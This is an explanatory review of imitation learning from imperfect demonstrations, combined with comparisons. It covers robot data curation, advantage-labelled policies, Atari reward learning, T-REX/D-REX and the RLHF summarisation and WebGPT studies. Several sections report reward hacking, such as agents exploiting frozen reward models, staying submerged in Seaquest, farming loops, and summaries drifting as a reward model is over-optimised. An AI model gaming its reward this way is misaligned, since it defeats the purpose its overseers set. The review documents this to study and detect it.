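Agia and colleagues report that diffusion policies trained on less than 33% of the demonstrations could match the state of the art on robomimic tasks, with similar gains on real robots. The same scores can help choose which newly recorded demonstrations to add. They also found that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse data than choosing at random. A demonstration can look excellent to a person and still make the policy worse, for example if it uses a delicate method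 that the policy can't carry out reliably.

Other methods rely on less direct signals. Demo-SCORE, which Agia and colleagues describe as the closest to their own method, trains a classifier to tell the policy's successful runs from its failed ones, then uses it to judge the demonstrations. They object that the classifier may rely on something that merely correlates with success. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also applies influence functions to robot data, and describes how to estimate how a training example affects the validation loss. Such a score is useful only if a lower validation loss leads to more success, and in robomimic it often didn't.

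CUPID avoids this problem by using the outcomes of real attempts, but it can credit a demonstration only for what happened in those attempts. If the robot never drops the can during the trial runs, a demonstration of picking it up from the floor is likely to get little credit. The developer might discard that demonstration and need it later.

### Keeping the poor data and labelling it

A developer can keep poor demonstrations in the training data by giving the policy an extra input that labels how good each recorded action was. The policy trains on all the data with the usual cloning loss and learns to imitate both good and bad actions, depending on the label. To run the robot, the developer fixes that input at "good".

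Suppose, as in the first example, that 20% of choices are wrong, and that the labels are right 90% of the time. Then 72% of all recorded choices are right and labelled "good", and 2% are wrong but labelled "good". A perfect imitator asked for good behaviour therefore chooses correctly 72/74 of the time, or 97%. Its chance of making ten right choices in a row rises from 11% to 76%.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, has built its recent models around this idea. They are vision-language-action models, which start from a network pretrained on images and text and learn to output robot commands. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model whose labels come from a second network, the value function. For each moment in a recording, the value function predicts the number of steps left before the task succeeds, with a minus sign. Failed attempts get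 a large negative value. The quality of a stretch of behaviour is its advantage:

advantage = reward during the stretch + value after it − value before it

The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step. Suppose it is folding a shirt and is expected to need 100 more steps, so the value is −100. Fifty steps later the value is −30. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, meaning the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations. If the shirt had slipped and the value were −90, the advantage would be −40. The computer adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise.

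The first labels of this kind come from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The team then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of one task and lets it practise. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes take over to correct the robot, as in HG-DAgger. The team always gives these corrections a positive label, which assumes the person acted well. It then retrains both networks on all the data for that task, including the failures, and can repeat the process.

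After practice, the robot had more than twice as many successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry as the version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and roughly half the failure rate on both. When it practised folding T-shirts and shorts without corrections, two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. Assembling boxes took more data. Successes per hour fell after the first round of 960 attempts, then rose to about twice the starting level after the second.

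Amin and colleagues also tried advantage-weighted regression, which resembles filtering. It uses the same attempts but gives poor actions little weight in the loss. The resulting policy folded laundry fairly reliably but slowly, with far fewer successes per hour than the policy trained with labels. It's unclear how much of the gap came from the labels, because the comparison covers one task and the two methods started from different versions of the pretrained model.

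In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the model trained on demonstrations often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Cloning alone would have needed demonstrations of the right fold from that position.

### More data, or only the best

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that describe each attempt in more detail. Each recording has a speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, and people mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake. An operator's missed grasp can therefore carry a mistake label while the retry that follows doesn't. The training data includes failed demonstrations and the attempts that π∗0.6 made while practising. When the robot is in use, the model receives labels for a quality of 5, no mistake, and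 a speed that only about 15% of the recorded attempts matched.

To compare labelling with filtering, Ai and colleagues ranked their demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained eight models from scratch, on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the data, with and without labels. As they added weaker demonstrations, performance kept improving with labels but could fall without them. The fall agrees with the result for robomimic's plain clone on Square. The improvement suggests that the weaker demonstrations contained useful information, which a clone trained without labels couldn't separate from the mistakes.

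Strict filtering can also remove variety. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first model did much worse on short tasks it had never seen, such as wiping a pair of headphones. A filter that favours smooth, familiar demonstrations would tend to remove these diverse recordings.

The evidence for labelling at this scale comes from Physical Intelligence's own tests. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) notes that the company compared π0.7 with its earlier models, and that the lack of widely accepted benchmarks makes outside checks difficult. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a trial service that lets other developers fine-tune its latest models on their own data, which could make independent comparisons easier.

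Filtering is still useful because labelling requires somebody to rate the recordings or mark which attempts succeeded, and π∗0.6 also needs people to reset the scene between attempts. For a small project with a few hundred demonstrations, deleting the obvious failures may take less work, as the test with the thrown cans suggests. Labels also can't supply a skill that is missing from the data. If no demonstration shows a fitted sheet folded well, a policy given a quality label of 5 has to extrapolate from worse folds.

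## Games learned from play, from comparisons and from both

Physical Intelligence's robots learned from rated attempts, but they still learned by imitating them. An agent trained against a reward can go further, because the reward can favour behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Atari games make it easy to compare the two approaches because each game keeps a score, which researchers can hide during training and then use to measure how well the agent plays. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this with nine games, training agents on demonstrations alone, on comparisons alone, and on both.

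### Training with the score covered up

An expert game tester recorded demonstrations of each game, from about 12 minutes of Breakout to 84 minutes of Q\*bert. The agent was a neural network that acted 15 times a second. It estimated how much reward would follow each of 18 joystick actions and usually took the action with the highest estimate. The team blacked out the score on the screen so that the network couldn't read it.

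The agent learned to imitate the tester through a loss related to the cloning loss. This loss is zero only when the estimate for the tester's action exceeds every other estimate by at least 1. If the tester's action had an estimate of 5.0 and the next best had 4.6, the loss would be 0.6. The demonstrations stayed in the training data, so the agent kept learning to prefer the tester's choices until training ended.

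The comparisons followed a method Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. A judge watches two clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picks the better one or calls them equal. The reward model scores every moment of play, and a clip's score is the sum of those scores. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that the judge prefers one to the other, as it does for text. Ibarz and colleagues also assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either choice therefore never falls below 5%, and a single mistaken label can add at most 3.0 to the loss.

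Training on both signals went as follows:

1. The agent learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. It plays, and the judge compares 500 pairs of clips from its games.
3. The computer fits the reward model to these comparisons.
4. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the model.
5. The agent plays another 100,000 steps and learns from the model's rewards. The judge compares some of the new clips, the computer updates the reward model, and this step repeats 500 times.

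The full schedule used 6,800 labels, and shorter ones used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The team assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, so 6,800 labels would take about nine hours. The agent played 50 million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play, and the judge saw less than 1% of those steps.

In most runs the judge was a program that picked whichever clip had earned more points. This made it practical to run many experiments, but the program gave cleaner and more consistent labels than people would.

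### Beating the imitator without matching the tester

Ibarz and colleagues report in their results section that both signals together beat imitation alone in eight games, all but Private Eye, but their abstract gives the number as seven. The two counts appear to refer to different amounts of feedback, because the discussion section links seven to about 1,000 comparisons. In six games, the combination beat imitation alone in every version of the experiment, however few labels it used.

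The imitator was often easy to outscore. The table compares the tester's average score with those of agents trained on the full 6,800 simulated labels. The agents in the last column also received some labels generated automatically from the demonstrations.

| Game | Tester | Comparisons alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
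| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

When it learned from both play and comparisons, the agent passed the tester's average in three games and fell well short in the other six. It did worst in Seaquest, where it never learned to bring its submarine up for air. The team had replaced the signal that a game had ended with a small penalty, which the agent could outweigh by staying down and shooting more enemies.

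The learning algorithm also affects these scores. Ibarz and colleagues' agent, trained on comparisons alone, scored 5,800 in Q\*bert and 1,600 in Enduro. Christiano and colleagues' agent, trained on 5,500 comparisons with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 13,000 and 0. When an agent trained on comparisons scores poorly in one game, the algorithm may therefore be partly responsible.

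### Reaching the first reward

Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest example of what demonstrations supply. The player explores a maze, and an agent that moves at random almost never earns a point. If the first points required ten exact choices among 18 actions, random play would find them about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. When neither of the two clips being compared shows progress, the judge can only call them equal. The reward model then has almost nothing to learn from, and the agent gets no guidance towards its first points.

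A demonstration gets the agent past this obstacle by showing it a route to the points. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, considerably improved scores in the games that depended on them. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

As with text, demonstrations carry more information than comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons supply only a few hundred bits an hour. An hour of play contains 54,000 recorded decisions, though many are easy to predict from the ones before. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

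Comparisons can make up for a weak demonstrator. The tester who demonstrated Enduro, a driving game, played fairly poorly, but the agent outscored the tester in every version of the experiment and did better without the demonstrations than with them. When the team phased out the imitation loss during training, the score rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so no single setting suited every game.

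The automatic labels had similarly mixed effects. The computer paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and always marked the demonstration as better. These labels took no human time and helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. Without them, ordinary comparisons made the agent much worse at Private Eye. But the automatic labels hurt in Breakout, where a good player knocks a tunnel through the wall of bricks and sends the ball behind it. The tester never did this, so the labels favoured a weaker strategy.

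Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward. A clip worth 11 points beats one worth 10, and so does a clip worth 100. To learn how far apart 11 and 100 are, the reward model needs other comparisons that include clips with values in between.

### What happened with human judges

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the combined training with human judges who had no experience of reinforcement learning and were hired as contractors. In most games the agents did about as well as with the simulated judge. They did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The team made only one run of each kind with people, so small differences are not reliable.

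The contractors got roughly 5% to 10% of their labels wrong. When the team added errors to the simulated labels at similar rates, performance fell in Montezuma's Revenge but hardly fell in most other games.

The other cause was that people rewarded something other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying loses no points, and the agent learned to be passive. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball more than scoring points, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This could have helped in the maze games, but agents got stuck repeating behaviour that made no progress.

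### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. To look for it, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This should have made the task easier, since the reward model was already good from the start.

The new agent did not do much better than the original in any game, and it did far worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. These runs were an extreme case of over-optimisation, in which the model's predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

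One weakness of the reward models was that their rewards matched the score less closely over a second or two than over long stretches of play, where the match was usually good. For example, a model might give some reward when the character approaches a treasure and some when the character takes it. The total over a whole game looks right as long as the agent always does both, but an agent could collect the first reward indefinitely by walking back and forth in front of the treasure.

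In the original runs, the judge kept labelling new clips. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips, the judge marked it down, and the reward model changed. Scores sometimes fell temporarily while the model's reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only with frozen reward models. This protection depends on the quality of the judge's labels. The contractors who liked to see the ball hit kept rewarding the behaviour that lowered the score in Pong, and more labels would not necessarily have corrected that preference.

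### How far a clone can pass its demonstrators

Ibarz and colleagues state that an imitator can't significantly exceed human performance. This is a reasonable rule for a policy that samples its actions from the demonstrators' distribution and so repeats their mistakes. But a developer can also sample at a low temperature, which makes likely actions even likelier. The temperature t changes each probability p to

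p^(1/t)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the players in a chess dataset choose the best move in a certain position 60% of the time and each of four bad moves 10% of the time. At a temperature of t = 1, a perfect clone also plays the best move 60% of the time. At t = 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, so the best move's probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. When t is close to zero, the clone plays the best move almost every time. This can happen even if no single player is that reliable, because the players as a group choose the best move more often than any one bad move.

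If 70% of the players fall into the same trap and 30% avoid it, lowering the temperature to t = 0.5 cuts the clone's chance of avoiding it from 30% to 16%. As t approaches zero, the clone almost always falls in. Low temperature works like a majority vote, which cancels errors that players make independently and reinforces those they share.

In the 2024 paper *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues reported that a chess network trained only to imitate game records could sometimes outplay every player in its data when it sampled moves at a low temperature. An imitator can therefore surpass its demonstrators where their errors differ, but the cloning loss doesn't indicate which of their shared habits are mistakes.

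### Learning a reward from ranked failures

If the players who avoided a trap tended to win, a reward fitted to a ranking of games by result can favour avoiding it, even though most players fell in. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method based on this idea, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation).

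T-REX starts with a few demonstrations ranked from worst to best, which may all be poor. It cuts clips from pairs of demonstrations and trains a reward model to score the clip from the better demonstration higher, using the same kind of loss as in the experiments above. An agent then learns to play by reinforcement learning against that reward. Nobody judges the agent's attempts, so the human work is finished before the agent starts to play.

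For the Atari tests, the team took 12 demonstrations per game from agents at various early stages of training and ranked them by their true scores. A person could supply such a ranking with at most 66 comparisons, one for each pair. The clones in the table were at a disadvantage because they were trained only on what was on the screen, so a separate model had to infer the demonstrator's actions first.

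| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and the behavioural clone scored below the average demonstration in all eight. The scores come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

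T-REX scored higher than Ibarz and colleagues' combined method in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, using far fewer comparisons and much worse demonstrations. It scored lower in Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. The comparison is loose because ranking two whole games is a different task from judging two clips, and the training procedures also differed.

### When the trend continues and when it doesn't

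T-REX assumes that whatever distinguishes mediocre play from bad play also distinguishes good play from mediocre play. This is plausible in Breakout, because better players break more bricks. If the ranked demonstrations break 5, 10 and 20 bricks, a reward that counts bricks fits the ranking, and an agent trained on it is rewarded for breaking 100.

The hardest test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, used only the nine worst demonstrations, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX reached 46.9, compared with 7.7 for the clone and 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. The demonstrator had crawled, and the T-REX agent learned to crawl faster. It had a reward for moving like the better demonstrations, but no example of running upright.

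The trend can mislead, as it did in Pong. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Among weak players, a longer game probably means a narrower defeat, so length would fit the ranking well, but the same reward would penalise a strong player for winning quickly. The agent still lost, though by less than the demonstrators. This resembles the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues found in clones, except that here the reward model, rather than the policy, picks up the accidental cue.

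In Hero, the agent scored 0 and the reward extrapolated badly. Brown and colleagues suspect that mazes and competing objectives make the game harder to learn from rankings. The same weakness appeared with demonstrations by human novices. T-REX beat the best novice's score in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but fell well short of it in Ms Pacman and scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, T-REX covered a distance of 7.3 when it learned from the better of two sets of demonstrations, compared with 26.6 for the behavioural clone and 54.6 for the best demonstration.

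The enormous Q\*bert score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learned reward matched the true score poorly. The agent trained on that reward scored highly because it happened to discover that it could repeatedly lure an enemy over the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rank the Atari demonstrations. The majority of six answers for each pair agreed with the true scores for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Agents trained on these rankings still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the rankings were the least accurate, the score fell from 587 to almost nothing. Accuracy alone doesn't predict success, since the Beam Rider agent did well with rankings that were only 63% accurate. The team also ranked the demonstrations for the simulated bodies by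 when the demonstrating agent had made them, assuming that it improved with practice. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases.

### Making the ranking with noise

Some demonstrations come without a ranking, or are too similar to rank. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, produce a ranking from unranked demonstrations by making a clone play progressively worse. Their method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), first clones the demonstrator. The clone then plays many games in which random actions replace some of its own. In the Atari tests, the chance of a random action was 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with 20 games at each level. D-REX ranks games with a lower chance of random actions above games with a higher chance, then proceeds like T-REX.

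If the clone picks the best action with probability b, and the computer picks a random action with probability ε, then in a game with many possible actions the share of bad actions is about

1 − b(1 − ε)

With b = 0.8, this share is 22% at the lowest noise level and rises to 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% as the noise increases. The ranking is therefore right on average, as long as the clone is clearly better than random play.

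This time the clones could see the demonstrator's actions and came much closer to the average demonstration.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 248 |
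| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks without any human judgement, though in Q\*bert it did so by using a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, the clone won, but the agent trained from it with D-REX lost. A reward of 1 for every step survived also did better than D-REX in Pong but worse in the other Atari games, so D-REX usually learned more than how to stay alive.

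The clones in the table beat the average demonstration in Pong, Q\*bert and, narrowly, Seaquest. Brown and colleagues expect a clone to do at most slightly better than its demonstrator, and only if the demonstrator's mistakes are spread almost evenly at random. The clone's Q\*bert scores varied so widely from one game to the next that its lead there proves little.

They also give a condition that guarantees a better result than the demonstrator's, for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

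best possible total − demonstrator's total > P + 2E / (1 − γ)

E is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation, and P measures how far the trained policy's features are from those of the best policy. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, E = 0.01 and P = 1, the right side is 3. If the best possible total is 50, the guarantee covers a demonstrator who scores 40 but not one who scores 48. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat, provided the learned reward is still accurate. A developer can't check the condition in practice, because doing so requires knowing the true reward.

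Using added noise to rank play limits what the reward model can learn. Random actions produce clumsy play, so the model learns to tell clumsy play from the clone's own. It may learn nothing about a mistake that the clone makes at every noise level, or about a clever strategy that neither the clone nor the noise produces. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks. It also points out that T-REX and D-REX both optimise a fixed reward, which the agent can keep following in situations the demonstrations never covered. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models failed under similar conditions.

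### Checking a policy against many rewards

One way to detect such a failure is to score a policy under many rewards instead of one. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) describes B-REX, which generates many rewards that fit the ranking about equally well. The developer scores the policy under all of them and looks at the low end of the range. If one policy's predicted totals run from 90 to 110 and another's from 10 to 300, the first is the safer choice even though the second may have a higher average, because the second could be exploiting a feature whose value the ranking did not determine.

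B-REX is fast because it changes only the last layer of the reward network, so it can add up each demonstration's features once and reuse the totals. Generating 100,000 candidate rewards took about five minutes on a laptop, whereas a standard method needs more than ten hours of training for just one. Brown and Niekum suggest that the resulting bounds may help detect reward hacking. But the candidates all use the same features, so the method can miss an exploit that those features don't capture.

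### Good and bad demonstrations in one loss

The methods so far use demonstrations and comparisons at separate stages or turn one into the other. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which trains one reward model on comparisons, good demonstrations, deliberately bad ones, and rankings within each group, all at once. It treats a good demonstration as better than anything the agent does and a bad one as worse.

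For each item, the loss uses the probability of picking it from a group of that item and everything ranked below it. Suppose a good demonstration has a score of 3 and four of the agent's attempts each have a score of 1. The probability of picking the demonstration is e³/(e³ + 4e¹), or 65%, and the loss is 0.43. With a single attempt below it, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

The team tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with a program supplying all the feedback. When they mixed types of feedback, they used proportionally less of each, so the total amount of feedback is similar across the rows below. Higher numbers are better.

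| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mixture was best in every task. Good demonstrations alone were best in two tasks, and adding bad ones helped only in Cliff Walking, where the main thing to learn is not to step off the edge. Combining comparisons with good demonstrations did consistently well, but many of the differences between mixtures are no larger than the variation between runs. The team also left out a few Cliff Walking runs with extremely low scores.

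Given comparisons and good demonstrations, LEOPARD beat the common approach of learning a reward from demonstrations and then refining it with comparisons. It scored 5,650 on Half Cheetah, while the best version of the two-stage approach scored 1,540. Brown, Ek and Mullins did not include a behavioural clone, so the results don't show how well plain imitation would have done.

LEOPARD also brings back a form of the demonstrator ceiling. It ranks good demonstrations above the agent's current and future attempts, so those labels are wrong if the agent becomes better than the demonstrator. This mattered little in the tests, where the demonstrators were the best of several agents trained on the true reward. With a demonstrator like the Enduro tester, the labels would penalise the agent once it started to play better than the demonstrator.

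## Summaries and web research judged against the people who wrote the demonstrations

Text has no built-in score as an Atari game does, so researchers have to ask people which output is better. In two studies, OpenAI trained language models on demonstrations and then on comparisons, and had people judge the models' outputs against the demonstrators' own work. A clone that copied its demonstrators perfectly would be preferred about half the time.

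### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) took its demonstrations from Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Filtering left 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The team fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters to predict these summaries. They expected such clones to fall short, partly because the cloning loss penalizes an invented fact no more than an unexpected synonym.

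Contractors then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities. On a sample of pairs, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The team fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained the clone to maximize its reward, with a KL penalty.

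People preferred the 13-billion-parameter clone's summaries to the Reddit authors' 43% of the time. A model a tenth of that size was preferred 61% of the time after training on comparisons. The 6.7-billion-parameter version was preferred about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries. Judges gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of its summaries, 20% of those from the clone of the same size, and 23% of those by the Reddit authors.

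The Reddit users who wrote the summaries had never seen the researchers' criteria, while the contractors had been trained to apply them. The result therefore combines the effects of using comparisons and using better-instructed people. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have needed high-quality demonstrations produced with a similar amount of labour, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

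They also tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Judges rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of Reddit summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| The same, then trained on Reddit comparisons | 175 | 5.25 |
| Clone of news summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written news summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
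| T5, a larger clone of news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The model trained on Reddit comparisons did almost as well as a clone trained on news, though its summaries were much shorter. The human-written summaries did worse than the article's first three sentences, even after adjusting for length. The team examined 20 cases in which judges strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article, faults that a perfect clone would reproduce. These summaries were "highlights", often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

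### What happens when training pushes the score too far

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation by training a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. People compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit authors' own summaries. Light training improved the policies' summaries, but with further training, people's ratings fell while the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

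The reward models had some odd biases that a policy could exploit. The team added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of embarrassing stories, which don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time, perhaps because about two-thirds of the training posts concerned relationships, where such a question often belongs. The larger model scored the original higher 75% of the time, but it was still biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model rated the shorter version above the original less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred the shorter version about three-quarters of the time.

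A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the clone and keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, and the KL divergence from the clone has a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this divergence is 3.2. Reinforcement learning moved the final policies much further from the clone, to 14 for the larger model and 18 for the smaller. A divergence of 18 means that a summary from the trained policy is typically about 66 million (e¹⁸) times as likely under that policy as under the clone. At the same average score, people rated summaries from the two methods about equally.

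Over-optimisation can happen without a learned reward. ROUGE automatically measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When the team used it to choose among the clone's outputs, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. Resemblance to a demonstration was therefore a worse target than predicted human preference.

The clone's probabilities also predicted people's preferences poorly. When people compared two summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter clone, they preferred the one to which the clone gave the higher probability only 54% of the time, but they agreed with the reward model 70% of the time.

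### Answering questions with a browser

In the second study, the demonstrators worked for the researchers and followed criteria similar to the judges'. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. At each step the model wrote a command to do something such as run a search, follow a link or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer supported by the passages it had collected. Most questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

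The project needed demonstrations because a pretrained model hasn't learned the browser's commands. Contractors recorded 6,209 demonstrations using a graphical version of the browser. They also made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, checking whether the quoted sources supported each claim. About 16,000 of these trained the reward models, and the rest were for evaluation.

The largest model had 175 billion parameters. People's preferences were:

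| Contest | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the clone | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning against the clone | 58% |
| Best-of-64 against the demonstrators | 56% |

Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n brought little benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning. It can visit many more websites, then judge what it found. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from behaviour-cloned models and best-of-n, so it may have been easier to exploit with reinforcement learning.

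They also warn that a poorly tuned clone makes later training look better than it is. Choosing the sampling temperature and the number of passes through the demonstrations more carefully closed much of the gap they had first seen between the clone and reinforcement learning. The best clones were usually trained past the point of lowest validation loss, so prediction error was again a poor guide to performance.

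### Whether a clone could have reached 56%

Nakano and colleagues took the 56% result as evidence that the comparisons were essential, because imitation alone shouldn't be expected to exceed 50%. They added that a clone might still exceed 50% by being a "less noisy policy". As in the chess example, a clone that favours its most probable choices would repeat fewer of its demonstrators' rare, unrelated lapses, such as forgetting to cite a source.

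T5 learned only from human-written news summaries but received a higher average rating than they did, at almost the same length. It copied heavily from the articles, which probably helped it avoid the unsupported information in some of those summaries. A score above 50% against human demonstrations therefore doesn't prove that a model learned from comparisons.

But for WebGPT, the other results suggest that noise reduction wasn't enough to make the clone as good as the demonstrators. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across the comparisons, we can estimate how the clone would have done against them. Best-of-64 had odds of 68 to 32, or 2.13, against the clone and 56 to 44, or 1.27, against the demonstrators. The clone's odds against the demonstrators would then be 1.27/2.13 = 0.60, or a win rate of about 37%. On this estimate, the clone was clearly worse than the people it imitated, and selection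 by the reward model made up the difference.

### What the same hours would have bought

A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10. Comparisons took only a third less time because contractors had to check two answers and their references. In total, the demonstrations took about 1,550 hours and the comparisons about 3,590. The methods that beat the clone used both, so they required more than three times as much human labour as the clone did.

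Nakano and colleagues did not train a clone with the same total budget, but their results allow a rough estimate. The hours spent on comparisons would have paid for about 14,400 more demonstrations, making the set 3.3 times as large, or about 1.7 doublings. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the clone's score under a separate reward model by about 0.13. The larger set would therefore add about 0.22, and

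1 / (1 + e^−0.22) = 0.55

so people would prefer the better-trained clone to the original about 55% of the time. Reinforcement learning achieved 58%. The estimate assumes that the trend continues beyond the data the team collected, but it suggests that most of reinforcement learning's advantage could have come from more cloning.

Best-of-64's 68% is much harder to explain this way. Making 64 attempts at every question takes more computing time whenever somebody uses the system, but a clone would gain little from those attempts without a usable score for choosing between them. The comparisons provided that score, and the summarisation study suggests that the clone's own probabilities would be a poor substitute.

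### Two routes that should arrive at the same policy

The comparisons added information that the demonstrations lacked, because people had read the models' outputs and chosen between them. It's less obvious why developers should train a reward model on the comparisons. DPO trains the policy on them directly, yet several studies have found that training a separate reward model and sampling new outputs works better. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, and it then labels the policy's new outputs, so neither step adds new human judgements.

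Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the extra stage makes no difference. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and people prefer A to B in three of four comparisons. In the two-stage route, the best-fitting scores differ by log 3, or 1.10. If training rewards variety instead of closeness to a clone, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^score, so A gets 75%. The direct route fits the difference between the policy's log-probabilities instead of the difference between scores. The best fit is also log 3, so A again gets 75%.

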